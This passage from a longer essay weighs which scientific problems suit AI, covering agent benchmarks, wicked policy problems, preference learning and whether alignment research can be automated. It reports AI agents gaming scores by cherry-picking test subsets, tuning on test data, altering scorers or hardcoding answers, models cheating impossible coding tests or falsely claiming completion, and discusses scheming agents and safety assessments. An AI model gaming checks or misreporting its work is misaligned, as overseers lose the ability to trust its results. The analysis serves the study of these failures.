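This gave 97,659 environments from 7,110 collections of code in ten disciplines. Three researchers examined a sample of 600 and unanimously approved 95.5% of them. Zhang and colleagues used successful attempts at these tasks to train a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and its success rate on a benchmark of scientific programs rose from 26.5% to 33.3%. That is a modest gain, and much larger models also fail most tasks on some scientific benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was new in July 2026, passes 28.7% of GeneBench-Pro, a test of complex scientific analyses.

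The system accepts only code that comes with scientific data and a published paper. Fields whose researchers seldom share code or data will therefore provide few environments, just as they provide few examples for a specialised model. The companies that train the models now have to meet the data condition, rather than the scientists who want an answer, but the same fields still lack code and data.

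Pretraining also cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. Cell biology is the clearest case, because the literature does not contain the responses of cells that biologists have never altered. The leading teams in the 2026 cell contest looked for real experiments even though they had access to strong general models.

### Are a clear objective and a checker still needed?

A clear objective matters more as programs get better at exploiting an unclear one. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the paper, code and data behind published scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve on the reported scores. In a pilot with 12 tasks, the agents gamed the score on five by reporting results for only a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose settings, altering the scoring method, or writing the answers directly into the program. Zhong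 and colleagues point out that this need not involve bad intent, since the published code often did not clearly define the score or fix the division between training and test data.

They then rebuilt the tasks for a test they call AGENT4SCI. They reproduced each published result, fixed the division of the data and hid the test set from the agent. A second agent did the scoring and a third searched the record for cheating. Neither the auditing agents nor the people who spot-checked their work found any. The stated objective hadn't changed, so the difference came from the work people put into closing gaps in the checker.

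In laboratory science, general models can produce candidates faster than anyone can check them. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence from which biologists made the gene-editing tool. By early October, nobody had established what the system does, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

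The discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

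Even without the dispute, the case would be weak evidence that general models don't need a checker. The agents searched databases that biologists had spent decades filling, which met the data condition. They returned a candidate, and finding out what the enzymes do takes experiments. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was ready for use as soon as Lean accepted it, and its correctness doesn't depend on how much Alpöge guided it.

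### General and specialised models on the same problems

General models can already be the better choice for small sets of molecules, as Ostarkov and colleagues found for water solubility. In that comparison, the general model made the predictions itself. Researchers have since also compared general and specialised models by having a general model write and train a specialised one.

AGENT4SCI does this on 20 benchmarks in 11 scientific fields, from forecasting carbon to mapping terrain on Mars. Each agent had eight graphics processors and 12 hours. Zhong and colleagues measure progress as a percentage of the best published score. If b is that score and s is the agent's, and higher is better, the improvement is

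100 × (s − b) / |b|.

On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the best published result. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on those results by 10.4% on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 4.4%, and both models were several releases old when the findings came out in October 2026. The largest gain on each benchmark ranged from 1.1%, for predicting the effects of protein mutations, to 64.4%, for calculating power flow through a grid.

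Percentage improvements depend heavily on the starting point. On one Mars task, Claude raised the score by 84%, from 16.5 to 30.4, mostly by replacing the original detection network with one better suited to the task. This is useful, but such a large gain from a standard substitution means the published baseline was weak.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that nearly all the gains came from routine engineering, such as adjusting the learning rate or making a network deeper, and that the agents seldom used ideas specific to the scientific problem. When the team added instructions on how to generate research ideas, manage experiments and work through checklists, Claude's average gain rose to 20.1%, and its changes became more varied and more closely tied to the science. The agents' default way of working therefore explains part of the shortfall.

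Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems*, built a harder comparison from 12 problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. They scored each problem with the measure its field uses to compare methods. They also ran two reference solutions, one using no knowledge of the field and one reproducing a published expert method. Eight general models then worked on the problems offline, with 0.1 to 12 gigabytes of data per problem.

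On seven of the 12 problems, at least one model beat the expert method on average. The other five involved estimating uncertainty, inferring causes or hidden quantities, and classifying patients across hospitals. One problem was to recognise autism from brain scans. Scanners differ between hospitals, so a model can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the condition and look accurate until someone tests it at a new hospital. Published methods are not very good at this either. Given one person with autism and one without, they rank the two correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

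In both studies, the agents did the work of a machine learning engineer on data that scientists had already collected. Both teams included only problems with a measurable score, and Avanesyan and colleagues also required that a solution be known to exist. The results are good evidence that general models make problems that pass the tests easier to attack, but they provide no evidence about problems that fail them.

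### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure both kinds of work. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

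Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, although they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their evidence comes largely from an experiment that all three helped to run, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers.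 For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agent's two papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to the researchers' own. But it tested them on small or artificial data sets, dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half its model budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

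The agent used AI reviewers as a kind of checker for its drafts. They raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, and they never recommended acceptance. The agent responded by adding caveats to its findings and continuing in the same direction. It could not turn the criticism into a better project, which supports the view that a checker alone does not make a problem ripe.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own solutions in mind. Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders over anonymous peer review because peer review is noisy. When a leading machine learning conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained on such decisions would learn a good deal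 of noise.

It is unclear whether the gap between models' performance on checkable tasks and on harder-to-verify ones is growing, because models are improving at both and there is no common scale for comparing the rates. Hours of human time measure progress on checkable tasks well, but a count of useful designs stays at zero until a model produces one, even if the designs are improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* has a similar limit, since the speed-up it documents may not extend to the harder-to-verify tasks.

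*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares how long a task models can complete according to benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published for real work inside the companies. At a success rate of 80%, Naam finds that the time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and that the gap widened between June and October. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of model ability. But even a gap a quarter of that size would matter to a laboratory that planned a project around the benchmark figures.

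### Three readings of the evidence

Specialised models still need all the conditions when a problem's answers depend on measurements or come in very large arrays. In weather forecasting, GraphCast describes the atmosphere with about 236 million numbers, so a language model that wrote 100 numbers a second would take 27 days to write out the forecast for six hours ahead. A general model can write the program that trains a forecasting network, as the agents in AGENT4SCI did for other problems, but the network still needs decades of records and a score to train on. The same is true for proteins, plasma and cells. The case for keeping all the conditions is weaker for small tables of molecules.

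Others hold that only the data condition has weakened. The mathematical results fit this view very well, because the models had no examples of the answers but did have a precise goal and a reliable checker. The failures also fit, since models did badly at designing evaluations and at open-ended research, where they had plenty to read but no reliable way to tell whether their work was good. This view is probably the best summary of the evidence up to December 2026, as long as it is limited to knowledge that people have already written down.

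OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model, which its developers trained without formal proof tools, is an awkward case for the checker condition. If models can learn from answers that only experts can judge, that condition may weaken next. But mathematicians agree about proofs far more than scientists agree about research plans, so moving from proofs to research plans is a large step.

The best argument that the tests are obsolete is historical. Each condition names something that people once had to provide because models could not, and models keep learning to provide it themselves. They now bring their own background knowledge, write scoring programs and train specialised models. In 2017, two careful researchers judged tasks that need long reasoning unsuitable for machine learning, but these are now among the tasks where AI is strongest. Excluding tasks without an easy way to check answers may be the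 same mistake in 2026. However, the progress on long reasoning came on tasks that had such a check, and there is no equally clear success yet on tasks that lack one.

Whether the view proves right depends mostly on whether skills that models learn in games, code and simulations, where practice is plentiful, carry over to fields where it is scarce. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra raised this question in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, and Narayanan, who doubts that progress will be so easy, agreed that this was what to watch for. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. If the original researchers started accepting the agents' papers, it would be the strongest evidence so far that a problem no longer needs an easy way to check answers to be ripe.

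## What happens when the goal itself is unclear or disputed?

Some problems have a goal that is disputed or unclear. A government cannot simply ask an optimiser for a good response to a pandemic, because its citizens disagree about what "good" means. Chemists of the 1770s who wanted to understand burning did not yet have the concepts to state the question. Two papers from 1973 are still the usual starting points for thinking about such problems.

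### What a well-structured problem requires

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, asked whether some problems are closed to computers because nobody has fully defined them. He collected six requirements that people had proposed for a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
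2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can represent the legal moves, and any other moves it might consider.
4. The solver can represent all the knowledge it might acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computing.

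Simon's requirements already include much of Hassabis's test. The first is close to a clear objective with a checker, the next two describe a search space, and the fifth amounts to a perfect simulator. Data are not among the requirements, probably because the programs Simon had in mind searched rather than learned from examples.

An ill-structured problem fails one or more of these requirements, and Simon showed that even the standard examples of well-structured problems do. A program that proves theorems in formal logic has a mechanical test of success and no outside world to predict. But people often prove theorems using outside ideas, such as an analogy with another proof, so nobody can list all the relevant knowledge in advance. A recent example is the polynomial route to the 9/4 exponent for matrix multiplication. In chess, a best move exists in principle, but no computer can calculate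 it, so a program picks the move with the best estimated value, and the opponent's reply may show that the estimate was wrong. Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and depends on the solver's power as much as on the problem. He thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that all problems start out ill-structured and that people have formalised some of them.

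### How an architect gives a problem structure

Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, and Simon expected the architect to multiply the budget by 1.5 or 2. No test distinguishes the right house from a wrong one. Nobody could list all the possible houses either, since people have built with ice and camel hides as well as brick.

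The architect copes by breaking the problem up. A house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs support, roofing, walls and utilities, and the utilities include heating. By then the problem is quite definite. The heating must keep the house at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside. If the outer surface is 4,000 square feet and each square foot loses 0.1 British thermal units (BTU) an hour per degree of difference, the system has to supply

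0.1 × 4,000 × 75 = 30,000 BTU an hour.

The client's request included none of these figures. The architect recalled the relevant requirements, or found them in a handbook, when working on the heating. Simon therefore described design as alternating between working on a small, well-structured problem and revising that problem when something in it brings new requirements to mind.

He acknowledged that an architect working this way may neglect connections between the parts, or undo an earlier decision after forgetting the reason for it. The order of work also affects the result, so an architect who starts with the facade will end up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

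### Wicked problems

Simon's client can at least move in and say whether the house suits, but Rittel and Webber (1973) wrote about problems in which many people live with the result and want different things from it. Their paper, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called the problems of social policy "wicked" and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of science, such as solving an equation, working out the structure of a compound or finding a checkmate in five moves, all of which AI now does well.

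They gave wicked problems ten properties. Four of them directly block optimisation, and each interferes with a different step of machine learning.

| Property of a wicked problem | Step that breaks | Example from a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| It has no definitive formulation, because what people need to know depends on which solution they have in mind | Choosing the model's inputs and outputs | A planner considering school closures needs data on children's contacts, while one considering sick pay needs data on who can afford to stay at home |
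| It has no stopping rule | Deciding when a search is finished, and how far ahead to count the consequences | Lost schooling may lower people's earnings forty years later |
| Its solutions are good or bad, not true or false | Labelling examples and computing the objective | People who agree on how many lives a closure saved may still disagree about whether it was worth it |
| Every attempt has lasting consequences, so there are no free trials | Collecting data by practice | No government can run 2020 again with different rules |

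The lack of a stopping rule is the least serious of these. Rittel and Webber observed that planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, but AlphaEvolve's search for better hexagon packings also stopped without proof that it had found the best one. Choosing how far ahead to count a plan's consequences is harder, because the choice can change which plan ranks best.

Governments also cannot freely test pandemic plans, which is a bigger obstacle. Weather forecasters cannot rerun the weather either, but they get a new case every day, and their forecasts do not change the weather. A pandemic plan changes the outcome, so a government observes only the results of the plan it chose. Comparing countries gives about 200 cases for COVID-19, but the countries differ in their populations' ages, their housing and how they counted deaths. Epidemiologists use simulators to make up for this.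 Simulators can be good at showing how an infection spreads through a given pattern of contacts, but they are less reliable at predicting how long people will obey the rules, which is often what a government needs to know.

### What is a good pandemic response?

Suppose that all these difficulties disappear, and a perfect simulator gives the results of three plans for an imaginary country.

| Plan | Deaths | Weeks of closed schools |
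|---|---|---|
| Long closure | 5,000 | 40 |
| Short closure | 9,000 | 10 |
| No closure | 20,000 | 0 |

An optimiser needs a single number, so somebody has to combine the two columns. The simplest way is

J = D + w·S,

where D is the number of deaths, S is the number of weeks that schools are closed, and w is the number of deaths that count as equally bad as one week of closure. The best plan has the lowest J. The long closure wins if w is below about 133, the short closure wins between 133 and 1,100, and no closure wins above that.

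Two officials who agree on every fact but set w at 120 and 150 could choose plans that differ by 4,000 deaths, and neither would have made a mistake that more data could correct. Economists estimate such trade-offs, for instance from how much people pay for safety, but people dispute whether those estimates should determine w. Rittel and Webber argued more generally that a society with many different values has no undisputable public good to maximise.

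The table's columns also reflect choices. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would give less weight to the deaths of older people, and adding a column for lost income would include people the table leaves out. *AI Thinking* (2024), a framework for using AI in practice, notes more generally that applied problems can usually be formulated in several ways, and that choosing among them means deciding what matters.

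This kind of problem can fail the three-part test even with an enormous search space and a perfect simulator, because the country as a whole has no clear objective, though any one citizen could supply one.

### Solving a question and posing it

A scientific goal can be unclear because nobody has yet formulated the question. In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) distinguish between an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". The easy problem is to find the best answer once somebody has specified the inputs, the outputs and a way to score them. It can still take years of engineering, as AlphaFold did. The hard problem is to come up with the question.

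Their best example is the discovery of oxygen. In the 18th century, chemists believed that a metal gives off a substance called phlogiston when it turns to a powder, or calx, on heating. In 1986 the program STAHLp "rediscovered" oxygen from two beliefs of the time:

- Mercury consists of calx of mercury and phlogiston.
- Calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas.

Substituting the first belief into the second makes calx of mercury a mixture of itself, phlogiston and the gas, which cannot be right. The program looked for the smallest change that would remove the contradiction and added the gas to the first belief, so that mercury and the gas together yield calx and phlogiston. We now call the gas oxygen.

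Battleday and Gershman object that the program's designers had already done the difficult part. Chemists in continental Europe did not think that air could take part in chemical combinations, so the second belief would have made little sense to them. Many also thought that substances could dissipate to nothing, so they would not have seen an unbalanced equation as a contradiction. And the evidence that metals other than lead gain weight when heated was mixed. The calculation was fairly simple once Antoine Lavoisier had decided that gases belonged to chemistry, found ways to account for their weight, and insisted that the total weight before and after a reaction be equal.

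According to Battleday and Gershman, a scientist has to decide which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints it must meet before the search for one can start. The scientist then usually finds that the problem was the wrong one and goes back to redefine it. They say this happens in ordinary research as well as in scientific revolutions, since most graduate students need two to five years to learn to pose worthwhile problems in their field.

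Once Lavoisier had the right concepts, other chemists could weigh the substances and see that the equations balanced, so the dispute could end. When a government responds to a pandemic, people can understand each other's positions completely and still disagree. A problem with an unformed goal may therefore become ripe later, but one with a disputed goal needs people to settle their differences, or at least agree on a way to decide.

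### When a clear objective misleads the search

Even a goal that everyone understands can be a poor guide to reaching it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens as the victim pulls. To escape, victims have to push their fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress.

They tested the idea by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method scores each robot by how close it ends to the exit and breeds from the best. Their alternative, novelty search, scores a robot only by how different its final position is from those of other robots:

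ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions among current robots and an archive of past ones. A robot that ends somewhere new gets a high score, wherever the exit is.

In the harder maze, dead ends run close to the exit, so a robot has to move away from the exit before it can reach it. Choosing parents by their closeness to the exit solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, no better than choosing them at random, which solved it in 4. Novelty search solved it in 39.

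AlphaTensor faced a similarly misleading score for Strassen's first move, but it kept its objective and learned to recognise promising positions. A misleading score is therefore a reason to look for a better one as well as to drop it.

Novelty search still tested whether each robot had reached the exit, but it did not use distance from the exit to choose parents. The method also depends on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, a robot could count as new by wandering off in any direction, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for search using the usual objective.

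Kenneth Stanley's interest in the subject came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a small set of variations. In an article from his university, UCF (2015), he recalls breeding a picture of a car without trying to. He and Joel Lehman based their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* on such stories.

Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested these stories experimentally in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They took six pictures that visitors had already bred and used the same software to evolve towards each one, scoring candidates by their resemblance to it. The best-known picture, a skull, had taken visitors 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images. Each new attempt used 150 images for up to 30,000 generations, or up to about 4.5 million images. None of the 20 attempts at the skull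 came close enough to count as a success. One of the 20 attempts at an eye, which had first taken 12 generations, succeeded. Attempts succeeded more than half the time only for the two simplest pictures. Scoring by resemblance to a skull discards the skull's ancestors, which looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

This is strong evidence that resemblance to a goal can be a bad measure of progress towards it, but much weaker evidence that people should give up goals. Woolley and Stanley chose the skull after visitors had found it, and they concede that someone who tried to breed it again from scratch would almost certainly fail. Picbreeder reliably produced interesting pictures, but someone who needs a vaccine for a particular virus needs a molecule that works against that virus, not just an interesting one.

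The history of AI in science fits a moderate version of the argument, in which a fixed objective can work once people with other aims have supplied the intermediate steps. AlphaFold 2 reached a fixed goal, but it relied on the attention mechanism, which other researchers had developed for translating languages, and on biologists' archive of protein structures.

### How far does breaking up the problem go?

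Simon's method works well for many of the problems in a pandemic. Predicting the shape of a viral protein, ranking candidate antibodies and forecasting next week's hospital admissions can each be scored. A government that used machine learning for these tasks would get real help without first agreeing on what a good pandemic response is.

The parts of a divided problem still interact. In spring 2020, English hospitals freed beds by discharging patients to care homes, many of them untested for Covid-19. A planner who scored only hospital capacity would have counted that as a success. Simon quotes an account of the British navy designing a battleship, in which some fourteen departments worked on separate parts, then met to compromise where their requirements clashed. But the First Sea Lord and his staff had set the ship's speed, range, guns and armour at the start, and the Board approved the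 final design. Breaking up the work succeeded there partly because somebody had the authority to set the goal, whereas in a wicked problem people dispute the goal.

Others doubt that simplifying a problem counts as solving it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) discusses Bongard problems, puzzles that show two sets of six drawings and ask what distinguishes them. One researcher turned these open-ended puzzles into a classification task that a neural network could learn, and on this view the researcher supplied most of the intelligence in the resulting system. Simon had already answered a similar charge by arguing that if all the real work lay in giving a problem its structure, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be difficult. Protein structure prediction supports his argument, because the question was clear for decades before anyone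 answered it well.

Policy analysts also have procedures for this stage, and Dunn describes some of them in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, which covers both ill-defined and wicked problems. These procedures can reveal that the officials above disagree about w, when they might otherwise spend months arguing about the death forecasts. But the procedures don't settle which value to use.

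### Can a program learn the objective from people's judgements?

Nobody has a formula for a graceful backflip, yet most people can say which of two attempts is better. Researchers use this to obtain an objective that nobody has to write down:

1. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer.
2. A model learns to give each answer a score r that fits those choices, usually by assuming that the probability of preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
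3. Another model trains to produce answers with high scores.

If people choose A over B 75% of the time, the scores should differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Chatbot developers have relied on it heavily since.

With this method, a goal no longer has to be expressible as a formula. The method works less well when people cannot see what they are judging. In the same 2017 work, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People judging a pandemic plan face a worse version of this problem, because the consequences they care about may be decades away and their choices show only which plan sounds best to them now.

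It also fails to settle disputes, and sometimes it cannot even represent them. Suppose three equally large groups of citizens rank the plans like this:

- Long closure, short closure, no closure.
- Short closure, no closure, long closure.
- No closure, long closure, short closure, because these citizens think that a short closure brings most of the costs and few of the benefits.

If two thirds of citizens prefer the long closure to the short one, two thirds prefer the short one to none, and two thirds prefer none to the long one, no set of scores can match all three preferences, because it would need r_long > r_short > r_none > r_long. The best fit gives all three plans the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair actually splits two to one. Economists have known about this kind of cycle since the 18th century. Most disagreements do not form a cycle, so the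 model does produce a ranking, but the ranking depends on who did the judging. For example, if the developers recruit more parents, closures will probably score worse.

Written rubrics are a variant of the same idea. Experts list criteria with points attached, such as five points for a plan that states when schools will reopen, and a language model marks each answer against the list. This costs little and makes the marking more consistent. But the points serve the same purpose as w, so whoever writes the rubric decides how much a week of school is worth. An optimiser can also exploit gaps in the rubric, as it can with any other checker. A rubric does allow people to have the dispute once, over a written document that others can object to.

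Picbreeder also suggests that people's preferences can change as they see new results, which limits what a program can measure beforehand. Its visitors picked a crescent they liked, then saw something in the images bred from it that they had not thought of wanting. Optimizing a score fitted to their early choices would probably have kept producing crescents. Researchers' goals often change in this way too, so a learned objective needs new judgements as the work goes on, and in science each one can take an expert hours.

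### Can language models help pose the question?

Simon thought that the programs of his day mainly lacked one thing they needed for ill-structured problems, a very large memory whose contents could be recalled at the right moment and change the problem. Language models now have something much like it. When asked about heating a house or closing schools, a model can list requirements that a planner might have forgotten, suggest several ways to formulate the task, and draft a scoring program for each. Simon expected that adding such a memory to known methods would be enough, and he may turn out to be largely right for the kind of difficulty the architect faces.

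It is harder to show that a model found the question itself than to show that it found an answer. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted research in information theory, proposes three levels of AI contribution. At F-0, people supply the problem and the AI looks for a solution. At F-1, people supply a broad aim and the AI proposes a subproblem or reformulation that substantially changes the direction of the research. At F-2, people give only general guidance about the field, and the AI identifies a question and explains why it is new and important before anyone chooses to pursue it.

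By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is F-0, since Bernhard Riemann posed the question. The polynomial route to 9/4 looks more like F-1. A claim of F-2 needs good records of how the work began, because a close variant of a human question does not qualify, nor does a motivation added afterwards. The dispute over how much people guided Claude to the CRISPR-like enzymes is partly about such records.

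Battleday and Gershman examined the AI Scientist, a 2024 system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers on machine learning. Its designers gave it working code, some suggested changes and the aim of reducing the model's error on held-out data. Most of its ideas were to split variables, add components or do both. Models have arguably improved enormously since then, but they still did poorly at the open-ended research that METR and Kirgis et al. tested in 2026.

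In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) similarly considers people still better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". He holds this view although he led the development of Adam, a robot that chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes, and thinks that progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule.

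A language model may well become good at this in science, where later results show whether a question was worth asking. In the pandemic example, it could already help the two officials see that they disagree about schools, not the virus, and show each of them how many deaths and lost weeks their value of w implies. The officials or their voters would still have to choose between 120 and 150.

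## Does alignment research fail the tests?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, including when the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. In the pandemic example, the two officials know what each plan would do but want different things. Alignment has almost the opposite problem. Researchers broadly agree that an AI should not deceive its developers, but nobody can yet measure whether a system cleverer than its developers is deceiving them.

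AI companies hope that AI can do much of this research, for a reason the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). If AI agents speed up the work of making AI more capable, but making it safe still depends on a few human researchers, those researchers will probably run out of time.

### How far each condition holds

The search space is large enough, because a training method combines many choices, such as which examples to use, what to reward and how long to train.

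Whether alignment research has a clear objective depends on the task. Researchers can use a set of test questions to score how often a model agrees with users who are wrong, but they have no such score for whether next year's model will turn against its developers.

Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to learn from and few experts to give feedback. But experimental data are plentiful, because researchers can copy a model, run it on any input, look at its internal activity and retrain it, all at computer speed. Biologists and neuroscientists have nothing like this access to cells and brains. A current model can therefore act as its own simulator, though it is only a stand-in for future models, which may behave differently.

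Researchers can quickly check how a model behaves on a test. But the most important claim is that a very capable system is safe, and the decisive check is to use the system and see what happens, which could cause the harm they want to prevent.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment research therefore needs dividing up before anyone can judge it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed a widely used division in a 2024 post. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a spectrum from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success and answers on which experts agree. With fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, it is harder to specify what makes an answer good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

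A fuzzy task may still have a right answer. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike says that the ground truth "is out there somewhere" but that researchers usually can't get it and have to build proxies for it.

Some tasks are fuzzy but easy to judge. Almost everyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, though nobody can write down an exact rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Averaging the answers of a hundred judges gets close to the truth if their mistakes are unrelated, but it doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

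Other tasks are hard to check only because checking is expensive. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* says that sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify is like splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A reader of the post expects AI to take over the tasks that are only expensive to check much sooner than the other hard ones, which would follow from the earlier point that a field can pay to make its checks cheaper.

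Carlsmith divides research by how people judge the results. He uses three headings, which the table sets against the tests of ripeness.

| Kind of research | How people judge a result | Example in alignment | Does it pass the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number goes up | Whether a measured score improves | Making a model flatter its users less | Yes, for the score |
| Normal science | By experiment, prediction or proof | Finding out whether a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves in other ways | Partly: experiments are quick, but people must interpret them |
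| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Writing the overall argument that a new system is safe | No: nothing else can check it in time |

The division depends on which checks are available, not on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A question can also change category. Ideas about how an AI might deceive its trainers were once purely theoretical, but researchers can now test some of them on real models.

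Carlsmith thinks that much alignment work is normal science, which people have a good record of judging. He is less hopeful about conceptual work because philosophers, futurists and political thinkers have disagreed for a very long time without settling much.

### The case that it fails

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to check that the next is safe, and people hand over more of the work each time. Each round must produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. An agent is scheming if it strategically pursues a hidden objective.

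They argue that the assessment could be convincing but badly wrong, for two main reasons, even if the agents are honest enough to be useful and none of them sabotages the research.

One reason is that researchers cannot safely measure the property they care about, so they have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the network, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. They must then judge how much they can infer about the real system from the results. Capabilities researchers have an easier time because they can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat.

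The other reason is that the evidence is hard to combine. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose researchers start with a 50% probability that the agent is scheming, and each paper reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent passes all ten with probability 1/2^10, and ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

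Now suppose that there is a probability q that the shared theory is false, and that a scheming agent would then pass every test. After ten passes the probability of scheming is

[q + (1 − q)/2^10] / [1 + q + (1 − q)/2^10].

With q = 0.1, this is about 9%, some ninety times higher. A thousand more papers of the same kind would hardly lower it, because the probability can never fall below q/(1 + q), which is also about 9%. Each paper could be sound on its own terms, but it would be a mistake to treat them as separate pieces of evidence.

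Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make mistakes like these too, but they expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers do not expect. For example, an agent might save a test under the file name "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one agent share the same weights and training, so they are likely to share blind spots. Agents can also write more papers than anyone has time to read.

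Some of the evidence comes from current models. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely stated that it had finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour in everyday use, where models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early, mostly on large or difficult tasks. People still catch many of these errors easily, but the worry is about tasks where such errors are hard for anyone to detect.

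Carlsmith gives a reason such behaviour matters for research in particular. People can judge a piece of work by examining it or the process that produced it. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still trust it because of its authors' reputations and the review it went through. A researcher usually has good reason to think that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. Evidence that models try to make poor work look good weakens that reason for trust where the work itself is hardest to judge.

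There are two leading proposals for a remedy. One is to train agents on tasks that people can mark and hope that the skill carries over to the rest. The other is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. For instance, two AIs could debate a claim until their disagreement comes down to a point small enough for a person to decide. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over without being able to mark the harder task. They also object that existing methods for splitting up a question have no satisfactory way to combine the answers when the uncertainties overlap, as in the ten papers.

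### Checks that are unsafe to run

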